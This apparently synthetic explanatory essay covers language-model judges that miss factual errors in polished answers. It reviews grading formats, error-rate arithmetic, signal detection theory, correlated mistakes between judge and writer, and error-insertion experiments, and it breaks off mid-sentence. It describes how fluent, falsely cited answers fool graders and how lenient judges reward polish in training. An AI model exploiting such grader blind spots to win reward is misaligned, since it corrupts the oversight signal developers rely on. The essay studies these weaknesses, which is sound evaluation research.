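# Language-model judges overlooking factual errors in fluent, polished answers

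## How language models grade answers, and how a wrong answer can win

A language-model judge is a language model that grades an answer, usually one written by another model, or chooses the better of two answers. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on leaderboards and to provide a training signal for new ones. Both uses rely on judges favoring better answers. One recurring failure is that a judge overlooks a factual error in a fluent, confident answer.

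In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired correct and wrong answers to everyday questions. One question is what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die. A language model invented that paper when told to make the answer look scholarly without changing its claim. The judge's prompt asked only for the factually correct answer, yet over 500 such pairs Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 79% of the time, and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B A4B did so 51% of the time, which is about chance.

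### Why models grade models

Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *From Generation to Judgment*, that these measures do badly on open-ended questions. Two good answers to the same question may have few words in common. Human graders can recognize both as good, but they are slow and expensive.

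In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using a language model to grade answers. They compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 expert votes on a set of 80 conversational questions, and with votes from a public site where users pick between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. It was also fast and could write out its reasons. But the 80% figure measures agreement about which answer people preferred. If a polished error fools the human voters too, a judge can agree with them every time and still miss the error.

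Language models now routinely grade answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations, and a language model does at least part of the grading in five of them, which together carry 60% of the weight. In one of these grading setups, the judge never receives the source files that the graded work cites. The prompt therefore instructs it not to fail an item merely because it can't check a source, and to look instead at whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". This rule is reasonable because a stricter one would fail honest work, but an invented citation can also be specific and well-formed.

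Verdicts also serve as training labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model writes two candidate answers to a prompt and a judge picks the better one. Developers use many such picks either to train a reward model, which scores answers to train another model, or to adjust the answering model directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing a human's probability of preferring an answer with the judge's, so any bias in the judge can distort the training objective. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models produce "rankings of possible responses" which can help train later versions of Claude.

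When a judge's scores are used as training rewards, the errors it misses can make a model less accurate. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One of the models gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when a lenient judge set the rewards, compared with 11 when it was trained against the answer key. The individual false claims that the judge had rewarded mostly didn't spread beyond their own training questions, but the form of rewarded answers did. When a grader rewarded length, the model wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge that rewards polish will therefore probably teach a model to write polished answers more reliably than it teaches the particular errors in them.

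### Three formats and two kinds of mistake

Language-model judges work in three formats, which Zheng and colleagues describe. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers, and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it is given one answer and returns a score or a verdict. The third format adds a reference answer, known or believed to be correct, for the judge to use as a standard. Grading without a reference answer is called reference-free, and the judge has only the question, the answer and its own knowledge to rely on.

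Each method has drawbacks. Pairwise comparison requires many judgements on a big leaderboard, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. A common precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Single-answer grading avoids both problems but can miss small differences between answers, and Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *Justice or Prejudice?* that scores given without a reference shift easily with context. A reference answer helps with facts, but many open-ended questions don't have one.

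Artificial Analysis uses all three methods. A panel of judges compares pairs of work products on tasks from 44 occupations. On a test about long PDF documents, a single judge checks each answer against one criterion at a time without seeing the PDF. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard exam questions, the judge compares each answer with the known answer.

When a judge gives plain verdicts of correct or wrong, it can go wrong in two directions. Suppose it grades 200 answers, with these invented counts:

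| | Judge marks it correct | Judge marks it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 141 | 9 | 150 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks as correct, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong, here 9 out of 150, or 6%. Overall the judge is right 171 times out of 200, or 85.5%, even though it accepts 40% of the wrong answers. Because 150 of the 200 answers are correct, a judge that accepted every answer would still score 75%.

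Published figures need careful reading for the same reason. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of mistakes consisted of accepting a wrong answer, but that share depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. In the table above, the corresponding share is 20 out of 29, or 69%, while the false acceptance rate is 40%. In a pairwise comparison between a right answer and a wrong one, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, because choosing the wrong answer also rejects the right one, and random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

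Making a judge stricter reduces how often it accepts wrong answers but increases how often it rejects correct ones, and making it more lenient does the opposite. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) therefore separates discriminability (how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones) from the decision criterion (how much apparent support it demands before accepting an answer). Strictness can harm a model trained on the judge's verdicts. Yue and Vance tightened one judge until it accepted only 35% of a model's answers. It then rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training on those verdicts, the model refused to answer for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training.

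### How the wrong answer wins

A judge could choose the answer about the phone that dies at 100% because it lacks information about what overcharging does. It could also identify the claim as false and still prefer the answer for some other quality. Or it could have answered the question correctly on its own, but the citation led it to choose the wrong answer.

A judge model that doesn't know the answer to a question can miss errors even in unpolished writing. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges tended to do a better job of grading other models' answers to questions they could answer themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of clinical uses, warns that a judge from the same model family as the writer may share its gaps in knowledge and so miss the errors that result. Polish still matters when the judge doesn't know the answer, because it may be the only difference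 the judge can detect between two answers. Preferring the answer that cites a source can then be reasonable, provided that the sources are usually real.

Preferring an answer despite recognising its error is stranger, but Yin and colleagues give an example. The question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer said hesitantly that there is no link between the vaccine and autism, while the wrong one said flatly that Wakefield documented a link. When the researchers had the judge model review a choice of the wrong answer, it wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but defended the choice on the grounds that this answer "more directly answers the question as posed". I wouldn't rely too heavily on one case. The original verdict came without reasons, so the review may be a rationalisation, and the question wrongly presupposes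 a link.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites work by Feuer and colleagues in which judges weighted quality criteria very unequally without being told to. Sometimes the weights are explicit. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common way of turning verdicts into rewards, in which the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true divided by the total of the positive weights. If a correct fact has weight 3, clear writing 2 and a cited source 1, a clear answer that cites a source but gets the fact wrong earns 3 out of 6, half the maximum, even if the judge catches the error.

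A wrong answer can mislead a language-model judge even when the judge can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues found a clear early example in GPT-4, which could solve certain elementary maths problems when asked separately but repeated other models' mistakes when grading their wrong solutions to the same problems. Showing the judge a reference solution greatly reduced such failures.

A single verdict doesn't show which of these has happened, but some evidence from inside the models suggests that ignorance can't be the only cause. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer was the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, below chance. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activations, matched the labels 84.6% of the time on the same judges.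 Part of that accuracy came from surface features such as length, but with those removed the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

So the judge often contained useful information that its verdict didn't reflect. But the probe learned from human labels, which the judge didn't have, and Mukherjee and Sitaram state that finding information in a model doesn't establish that the model used it. The labels also record human preferences, which aren't quite the same as checked facts. The probe's advantage over the judge disappeared on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

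### Judgment error and judgment bias

Much of the literature calls all of these failures biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to that in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. In their formula, a verdict ideally depends only on how well each answer does the task. In practice, it also depends on features of the answers that are irrelevant to the task (tone, length, layout) and on the context in which the judge sees the answers, such as a note that most people prefer answer B. Judgment bias occurs when a change in the irrelevant features or the context systematically shifts the verdict while quality stays fixed. A judgment error occurs when the judge misestimates the quality itself because it lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning ability.

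Zhou and colleagues' example of an error is a judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7 and explaining that 7 times 7 is 36. The judge just failed to check the multiplication, and nothing about the answer is especially appealing. Ye and colleagues listed a similar failure, overlooking faulty logic, as one of twelve biases, and counted any change of verdict after an edit as a sign of bias. Zhou and colleagues think this confuses what a judge can't do with what it tends to do.

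I think the distinction between error and bias is right and worth keeping, but the ways a wrong answer can win don't all fit it. A judge that doesn't know the facts makes an error. Being swayed by a fake citation counts as bias under the formula, because the citation changed the verdict while the facts stayed the same, though it may have done so by making the judge misestimate the answer's quality. The Wakefield case fits worst. If the judge detected the falsehood but put relevance first, it didn't misjudge the answer, and relevance is a legitimate criterion, so the judge only gave truth less weight than the researchers did.

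To separate bias from error, an experiment has to hold the question, the factual claims, the judge, its instructions and the order of the answers constant, change only the polish, and compare the verdicts before and after. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by having a model add an irrelevant feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They then report the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. Two reward models were each about 83% accurate on the unedited pairs but differed in bias, with the edits overturning 23% of one model's correct verdicts and 11% of the other's.

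Counting only the verdicts that flip from right to wrong after an edit can overstate bias. An unbiased judge guessing at random would also lose half its correct verdicts, so flips from wrong to right matter too. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, an imbalance that random guessing doesn't explain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, so most of its apparent bias looks like random flipping. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the edited pairs and removed those where it no longer agreed with the human preference. This excludes edits that accidentally changed the content, but it may also exclude edits persuasive enough to fool Gemini.

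By this standard, the phone question alone isn't enough to distinguish error from bias. That also requires the judge's verdict on the same pair with the citation removed, so that the wrong answer says only that phones die if charged past 100%. If the judge still picks the wrong answer, the Sokolov citation didn't cause its choice.

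## Theory: what a judge can detect without the right answer

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with the simplest way to judge without a reference answer, in which the judge answers the question itself and accepts the graded answer if they agree. How well the judge can grade then depends on how well it can solve the question, and a short formula relates the two.

### The judge as solver

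The model covers questions with k possible answers, one of them correct, and makes three assumptions:

1. The judge reaches its own answer independently of the one it is grading, and gets it right with probability c, its competence.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
3. The judge accepts the graded answer if it matches its own, and otherwise rejects it.

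The judge accepts a correct answer when it has found the correct answer too, which happens with probability c. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. The judge's own answer is wrong with probability 1 − c, and it then matches the graded answer with probability 1/(k − 1), so the false acceptance rate is (1 − c)/(k − 1).

Chen and colleagues measure discriminability by AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores the correct one higher, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the AUC is half of 1 plus the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the false acceptance rate, which is also its accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers. Putting in the two rates gives:

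AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

On four-option questions, a judge with a competence of 0.7 accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, it accepts only the correct one 63% of the time and gives both the same verdict 34% of the time. Its AUC is 0.63 plus half of 0.34, or 0.8.

At c = 1/k the formula gives an AUC of 0.5. A judge that guesses among four options will match correct and wrong answers equally often, 25% of the time, so its verdicts don't help distinguish the two. With free text, there are so many possible answers that two independent mistakes almost never coincide, and the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2. The judge with a competence of 0.7 would reach 0.85. It would accept almost no wrong answers but would still reject some correct ones.

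The results in *Variation in Verification* (2025) fit that picture. Judges recognized correct answers less often as problems got harder, while how often they rejected wrong answers did not vary predictably with difficulty. But judges do accept wrong free-text answers, so at least one of the three assumptions must fail.

### Shared mistakes

The second assumption is doubtful, because judges and writers learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a version with a free parameter ρ, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The AUC becomes ½ × (1 + c − ρ). If the judge in the example still accepts 70% of correct answers but also accepts half of the wrong ones, its AUC falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

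From here, c = 0.7 is the judge's competence only on the questions the writer gets right. A judge that also solved 70% of the questions the writer gets wrong could endorse at most 30% of the writer's wrong answers. A judge that endorses half of them can solve at most half of those questions.

Shared mistakes are also why competence above 1/k is necessary but not sufficient. On four-option questions, where 1/k is 0.25, a judge with a competence of 0.4 that endorses half of the wrong answers has an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than a coin toss. A judge with competence at or below 1/k can beat chance only if its mistakes match the writer's less often than they would under random guessing.

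Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. If the judge and writer agreed that often when both were wrong, and the judge was as competent on the questions the writer misses as on the rest, the judge with a competence of 0.7 would accept 18% of wrong answers instead of 10%, and its AUC would be 0.76. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

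Kim and colleagues then regraded the leaderboard, using one model's answers as the answer key. Models weaker than this "judge" got inflated scores because shared mistakes counted as correct, and stronger models lost points on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. The exercise illustrates the solver model but doesn't test it, because no judge read any of the answers.

A common remedy is to take the judge from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give reason to expect little from it. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

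p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.36, both will accept a given false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping r at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations, within and across model families, by using probes to read verdicts from the activations of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families reduced how often both accepted a false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. However, both models were judging fixed claims, and the errors of a writer and its judge may correlate more strongly.

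### How easy questions flatter a judge

A judge can also get a good AUC without reading the answers. Suppose a writer gets 80 of 100 easy questions right and 20 of 100 hard ones. The judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. It therefore accepts 80 of the 100 correct answers and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.8. That equals the score of the judge that solved 70% of its four-option questions.

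Chen and colleagues solve this by comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same question. The judge that goes by the question's difficulty gives every answer to a question the same verdict, so every comparison is a tie and its AUC drops to 0.5. The method requires several answers to each question, some correct and some wrong.

### Testing the solver model

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Haiku answered questions while a program repeatedly revised Haiku's instructions, keeping revisions that raised its score against the answer key. Claude Sonnet, the judge, scored the answers too, but the program did not use those scores. To measure Sonnet's competence separately, the researchers had it answer the questions itself. They treated the formula as a ceiling because shared mistakes and random noise both lower the AUC of a judge that is better than chance. They also tested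 Haiku as a judge on two of the three tasks.

| Task | Judge | Competence | Ceiling on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 (across questions) |
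| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 (across questions) |

Sonnet judged answers no better than chance on research mathematics, where its own answers were barely better than guessing, but it was a usable judge on the other two tasks. On the factual questions, comparing answers across questions would have given it a score of 0.86, but 0.12 of that would have come from differences in question difficulty.

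Haiku exceeded the ceiling on graduate science questions. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Haiku answered each question only once, so they couldn't remove the effect of difficulty. The other is that seeing a candidate answer with its reasoning may help a judge solve the question, making it more competent while grading than when answering alone. To fit the formula, Haiku's competence while grading would have to be about 0.69 instead of 0.54.

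Haiku solved slightly more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was much worse at grading answers to them. Haiku had also written those answers, so shared mistakes are a plausible explanation. If shared mistakes were the whole explanation, Haiku would have endorsed about 37% of the wrong answers and Sonnet about 10%. Noisier scoring could produce the same gap.

Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. On mathematics, they solved 8–21% of the questions and had AUCs of 0.31–0.57. On factual questions, they solved 33–80% and had AUCs of 0.67–0.80. Beating the guessing rate of 1/k doesn't guarantee an AUC above 0.5, as the graduate science results show most clearly. DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B solved 37% and 42% of those questions, against 25% for guessing, but their AUCs were 0.48 and 0.47. All these AUCs compare answers across questions, which probably inflates them on the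 factual task, where two of the four judges exceed the formula's ceiling by about 0.08 and 0.10.

The evidence supports the threshold better than the exact formula. A result below a ceiling is only weak confirmation, because many other theories would also predict it. *Do Before You Judge* and a finance benchmark with human-graded answers also link how well a model grades to how well it answers.

Published benchmark scores are a poor estimate of the competence used in the formula. Sonnet's accuracy on the graduate science questions was 84% when the researchers excluded questions it failed to finish, but 63% when they counted those as unsolved. Its accuracy was 55% on a similar set of newer questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

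### When checking is easier than solving

Chen and colleagues limit the model to questions with a single right answer and a judge with no rubric or outside evidence. They also exclude answers that a judge can check by a shortcut, such as looking at the units or testing one step of a proof. In those cases, a judge can catch an error in a problem it couldn't solve.

How much this matters depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models' accuracy at solving problems with their accuracy at checking solutions. Checking had a clear advantage on Sudoku, where finding a solution may take a long search but confirming one only requires looking for repeated digits. Checking a matrix product, by contrast, took essentially the same knowledge as computing it.

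In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models reviewed their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

A judge usually has less to check in an isolated fact than in a proof. If it doesn't know the year of a treaty, it can't tell from the sentence alone whether the stated year is right, unless the date is impossible. The solver model therefore probably fits short factual claims better than it fits proofs.

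### Discriminability and the decision criterion

The solver model doesn't account for leniency, because competence and the number of options alone determine both error rates. Yet an instruction to reject doubtful answers could change a judge's verdicts without changing its competence. Signal detection theory separates competence from leniency.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the standard version of signal detection theory in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In this version, applied to a judge, every answer produces some amount of apparent support. Correct answers produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for correct and wrong answers overlap. The judge accepts any answer whose support exceeds a threshold.

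Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* calculates both from rejection rates:

d′ = z(correct rejections) − z(false rejections)

c = ½ × (z(correct rejections) + z(false rejections))

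Correct rejections are the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and "false rejections" is short for the false rejection rate. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A negative c means the judge is lenient, and a positive c means it is strict. This c is unrelated to the competence c of the solver model.

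Here is what happens when a judge becomes more lenient and its discriminability stays the same:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| After | 60% | 8% | 1.68 | −0.59 | 76% |

The judge now misses 40% of wrong answers instead of 20%, but its accuracy has fallen by only four points, because it also rejects fewer correct answers. If three-quarters of the answers were correct, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 84% even though it would miss twice as many wrong answers.

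Judges can also shift toward strictness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five judges check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They varied the writer's account of how it had checked its own work, and whether each review was labeled with the restaurant it described. The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations with or without an account. But when the reviews had no labels, a detailed account raised the judges' rejection rate for good recommendations from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, although d′ didn't fall. Labels made these false rejections rarer, but three of the five judges still made more of them as the account became more detailed. The judges always had the review that exposed each error, so the result may not apply to errors that a judge has to catch from memory.

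Calculating d′ assumes that both bell curves have the same spread. If the spreads differ, a change in leniency alone can change d′. Stanislaw and Todorov note that testing this assumption requires ratings on a scale rather than accept-or-reject verdicts. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small language models using the probabilities they assigned to their own answers, and the assumption failed in all 42 conditions. Those models were answering questions, not grading, but small changes in a judge's d′ should still be interpreted with caution.

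### What the models predict about polish

In the solver model, polish has no effect because the judge compares the content of the graded answer with its own. If the judge's own answer is that a phone is safe at 100%, it will reject the claim that the phone dies, even if the graded answer supports that claim with an invented citation. If adding the citation changes the verdict, one of the model's assumptions has failed. The most likely one is independence, since a convincing wrong answer may bias the judge's own solution toward it. GPT-4, for example, copied mistakes in maths problems that it could solve alone.

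In signal detection theory, polish can affect a judge in several ways. If it adds the same apparent support to right and wrong answers, the criterion moves toward acceptance and d′ doesn't change. This is roughly the average pattern in judges of questions about images. The formulas can't distinguish a lower threshold from greater apparent support for every answer, because they depend only on the distance between support and threshold. Polish that helps wrong answers more than right ones reduces d′, while an explanation that exposes its own faults could increase it.

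The grading format also matters. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the answer with more apparent support, so it needs no threshold, and polish that helps both answers equally cancels out. With a d′ of 1.68, the judge would pick the correct answer about 88% of the time. If only the wrong answer is polished, and the polish adds one standard deviation of apparent support, accuracy would drop to about 69%. Polish would have to add more than 1.68 standard deviations to push accuracy below chance.

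## Experiments that insert errors and leave the style alone

To measure how often a judge misses factual errors, researchers can insert the errors themselves. They take a good answer, change a fact, keep the prose as fluent as before, and check whether the judge's score drops. For example, they might change the date Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and leave the rest of the answer the same.

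*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes test pairs without human labels by changing an answer in ways that can only make it worse, so the original is always the better of the two. The original can have faults, because they appear in both versions. KC's program alters numbers, deletes names, cuts or shuffles sentences, or pads the answer with repeated ones, and then shows each pair to the judge in both orders. These rules work in any language, but some of them also damage the prose, and KC notes that they don't cover subtle factual errors. The one judge tested, a small Qwen model, picked the original in 82% of its decided verdicts in English and 66% in Swahili. Those figures come from only ten source answers per language and combine all the kinds of damage, so they give little idea of how well the judge catches false facts. Other researchers keep the prose smooth by having a language model write the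 false version, but people then have to check that it contains the error.

This design tests only whether a judge detects an error. The original and altered answers have nearly the same length, tone and layout, so if the judge reliably scores the original higher, the changed fact must be the reason. But because the style stays the same, the design can't show whether polish caused the judge to miss an error. An experiment would also need to present the same error in plainer prose to test that.

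### Miss rates in 2024

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage its own answers in 22 specified ways. Graduate students reviewed every altered answer and counted a change as an error only if they thought it deserved a lower score. The final set of 2,400 altered answers included 516 with harmless changes, such as paraphrases, as controls. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

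GPT-4-Turbo introduced factual errors into 483 of the answers by swapping a fact for a related one, replacing a name, changing a number, negating a statement, adding a falsehood or deleting an essential fact. The table shows the share of these errors that each judge missed with the prompts that worked best overall.

| Judge | Single answer, no reference | Pairwise, no reference | Single answer, with reference |
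|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 58% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 69% | 1% |
| Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade | not tested | not tested | 62% |

The 87% miss rate for Llama 3 is based on the counts Doddapaneni and colleagues report: 385 misses in 443 graded answers. They give the rate as 95%, which doesn't match those counts.

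The columns aren't directly comparable because they define a miss differently. A miss in the first means the altered answer scored no lower than the original, while a miss in the second means the judge chose the original in at most one of the two orders. GPT-4-Turbo chose the false version in both orders for only 2 of 476 pairs. It declared a tie for 68, and for 128 its choice depended on the order, so most of its misses were failures to tell the two answers apart.

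In the third column, a miss means the judge gave the altered answer full marks, which makes the test much easier to pass. GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 11% of the false answers and 9 out of 10 to another 22%. Llama 3 missed only 1%, but mostly because it marks harshly, since it also withheld full marks from 87% of the harmless edits.

GPT-4-Turbo missed more than half of the errors when it graded altered answers one at a time. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these misses, because GPT-4-Turbo had written the original answers and so could produce the right facts when asked the question. It did better on reasoning problems, missing 25% of errors, probably because it could redo the calculations.

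### Why explicit criteria helped in only one format

Doddapaneni and colleagues also tried telling the judge what to look for. For factual questions, one prompt named a single criterion, whether the answer contained fabricated content. Another supplied a scoring rubric, and a third did both. In single-answer grading, all three raised the share of factual errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed from 54% to 73–76%. In pairwise comparison, naming the criterion lowered that share slightly, from 46% to 44%, and adding detailed rules lowered it to 42%. The rules without the criterion raised it to 63%.

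The scoring scale is probably part of the reason. The rubric prompts used a scale from 1 to 3, so the smallest possible deduction for a wrong date was half the range. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped a little.

The judge's written explanations also show that it sometimes noticed an error without taking marks off for it. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo search the explanations from missed cases for any mention of a mistake. It found mentions in 111 of the 356 misses under the criterion prompt, but in only 21 of 260 under the plain prompt. Counting these as detections makes the miss rates almost equal, at 51% with the criterion prompt and 50% with the plain one. Some of the mentions may concern a different mistake, but the criterion prompt often seems to have led the judge to comment on an error and then leave the score alone. A small error may not change a score, but noticing it is enough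 to decide a pairwise comparison, which would explain why the criterion helped there.

The rubric compares better with the plain prompt when the harmless edits are included. GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for 29% of these edits with the plain prompt and 4% with the rubric. If a changed score counts as a rejection, d′ is about 0.5 for the plain prompt and 1.1 for the rubric. The comparison is rough because the harmless edits came from every kind of question, not only factual ones. Still, it suggests that the rubric made the judge reluctant to change any score but may have improved the judge's ability to tell false edits from harmless ones.

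### Five versions of each answer

A test with one error per answer shows only whether the judge reacts. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores keep falling as an answer gets worse. For the experiments, which they ran in 2025, they took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. They made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase (A0) to a heavily corrupted one (A4).

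Their program first paraphrases the Wikipedia answer and marks the phrases that state facts. It skips any phrase that shares a word with the question, so that the answer stays on topic. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance. The program keeps roughly the top 80% and divides them into four groups, each mixing more and less important facts. The model then replaces one group at a time with plausible falsehoods, so each new version of the answer keeps the errors from the previous one.

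One question asks who the United States won its independence from. The A0 answer describes Independence Day, gives July 4, 1776 as the date of the Declaration, and says the colonies were no longer under British rule. The later versions change it as follows:

- **A1:** The date becomes August 5, 1776.
- **A2:** The year becomes 1781, and the vote for independence moves from two days earlier to "several days earlier".
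- **A3:** The federal holiday becomes "an unofficial event", and the vote moves from July 2 to August 2.
- **A4:** The colonies become "the United States of the Colonies" and escape Spanish rule.

The first three corrupted versions still answer the question correctly, because they name Britain. Some of the errors are also easy to spot without knowing any history. In A1, for example, a holiday called the Fourth of July celebrates an event on August 5.

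Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters served as judges. Each received the question, one version of the answer and the reference answer, and scored the version's factual correctness from 1 to 5. The correlation between score and level of corruption ranged from −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would mean the score fell by the same amount at every level. Methods that split an answer into claims and check each one had correlations of −0.82 to −0.87.

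For 20 questions, two evaluators compared the program's corrupted answers with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the version that better fitted its intended level. The result was a tie in 82.5% of the 80 comparisons involving A1–A4. This suggests the program's versions were about as good as the expert's, although the evaluators agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

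A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a judge missed errors. A judge that drops from 5 to 1 at the first false date has caught the error at once, but its correlation will be weaker than that of a judge that takes off one point per level. The test also suits methods that count claims, because each level falsifies a similar number of facts. The judges did better on a measure based only on whether the five versions came out in the right order, scoring between −0.70 and −0.86, while the claim-splitting methods scored between −0.94 and −0.96. So the gap remains, but most of the judges ranked most of the versions correctly. The judges were mostly small models and were given the reference answer, so the results don't show how a strong judge, or one without a reference, would do.

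### Checking one claim at a time

The best result came from the factual correctness score in RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the graded answer into short claims, such as "Congress adopted the Declaration on August 5, 1776".
2. It splits the reference answer in the same way.
3. A model decides whether the reference supports each claim in the answer, and whether the answer covers each claim in the reference.
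4. The program calculates precision (the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports) and recall (the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers), and combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference and the A1 version each contain six claims, and only the date differs. Precision and recall are both 5 out of 6, so the score is 0.83. An answer that left out two of the six claims and got the rest right would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 4 out of 6, for a score of 0.8.

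Fluent prose has less chance to influence this procedure than to influence an overall impression, because the checking model sees each claim without the answer's confident tone or layout. The model also doesn't have to decide how much one false date matters in an otherwise good paragraph, because the formula deducts a fixed amount. In Gharsallah and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as a judge, and the result was −0.83 when it only split the answers into claims and a small specialised model checked them. That comparison supports the method, but the experiment didn't vary how polished the answers were, so the resistance to fluent prose is inferred from how the procedure works.

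Claim checkers have weaknesses too. Ramprasad and Wallace, cited by Gharsallah and colleagues, found that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores that specialised checking models give, but has less effect on judges that simply follow a prompt. The formula also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong date lowers the score as much as a wrong conclusion.

Judges are worse at catching omissions when they split only the graded answer into claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave four newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, a reference and asked whether it supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. One prompt asked for an overall judgement, and another asked the judge to list the answer's claims first. The test answers were exact copies of the reference, popular misconceptions or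 incomplete answers.

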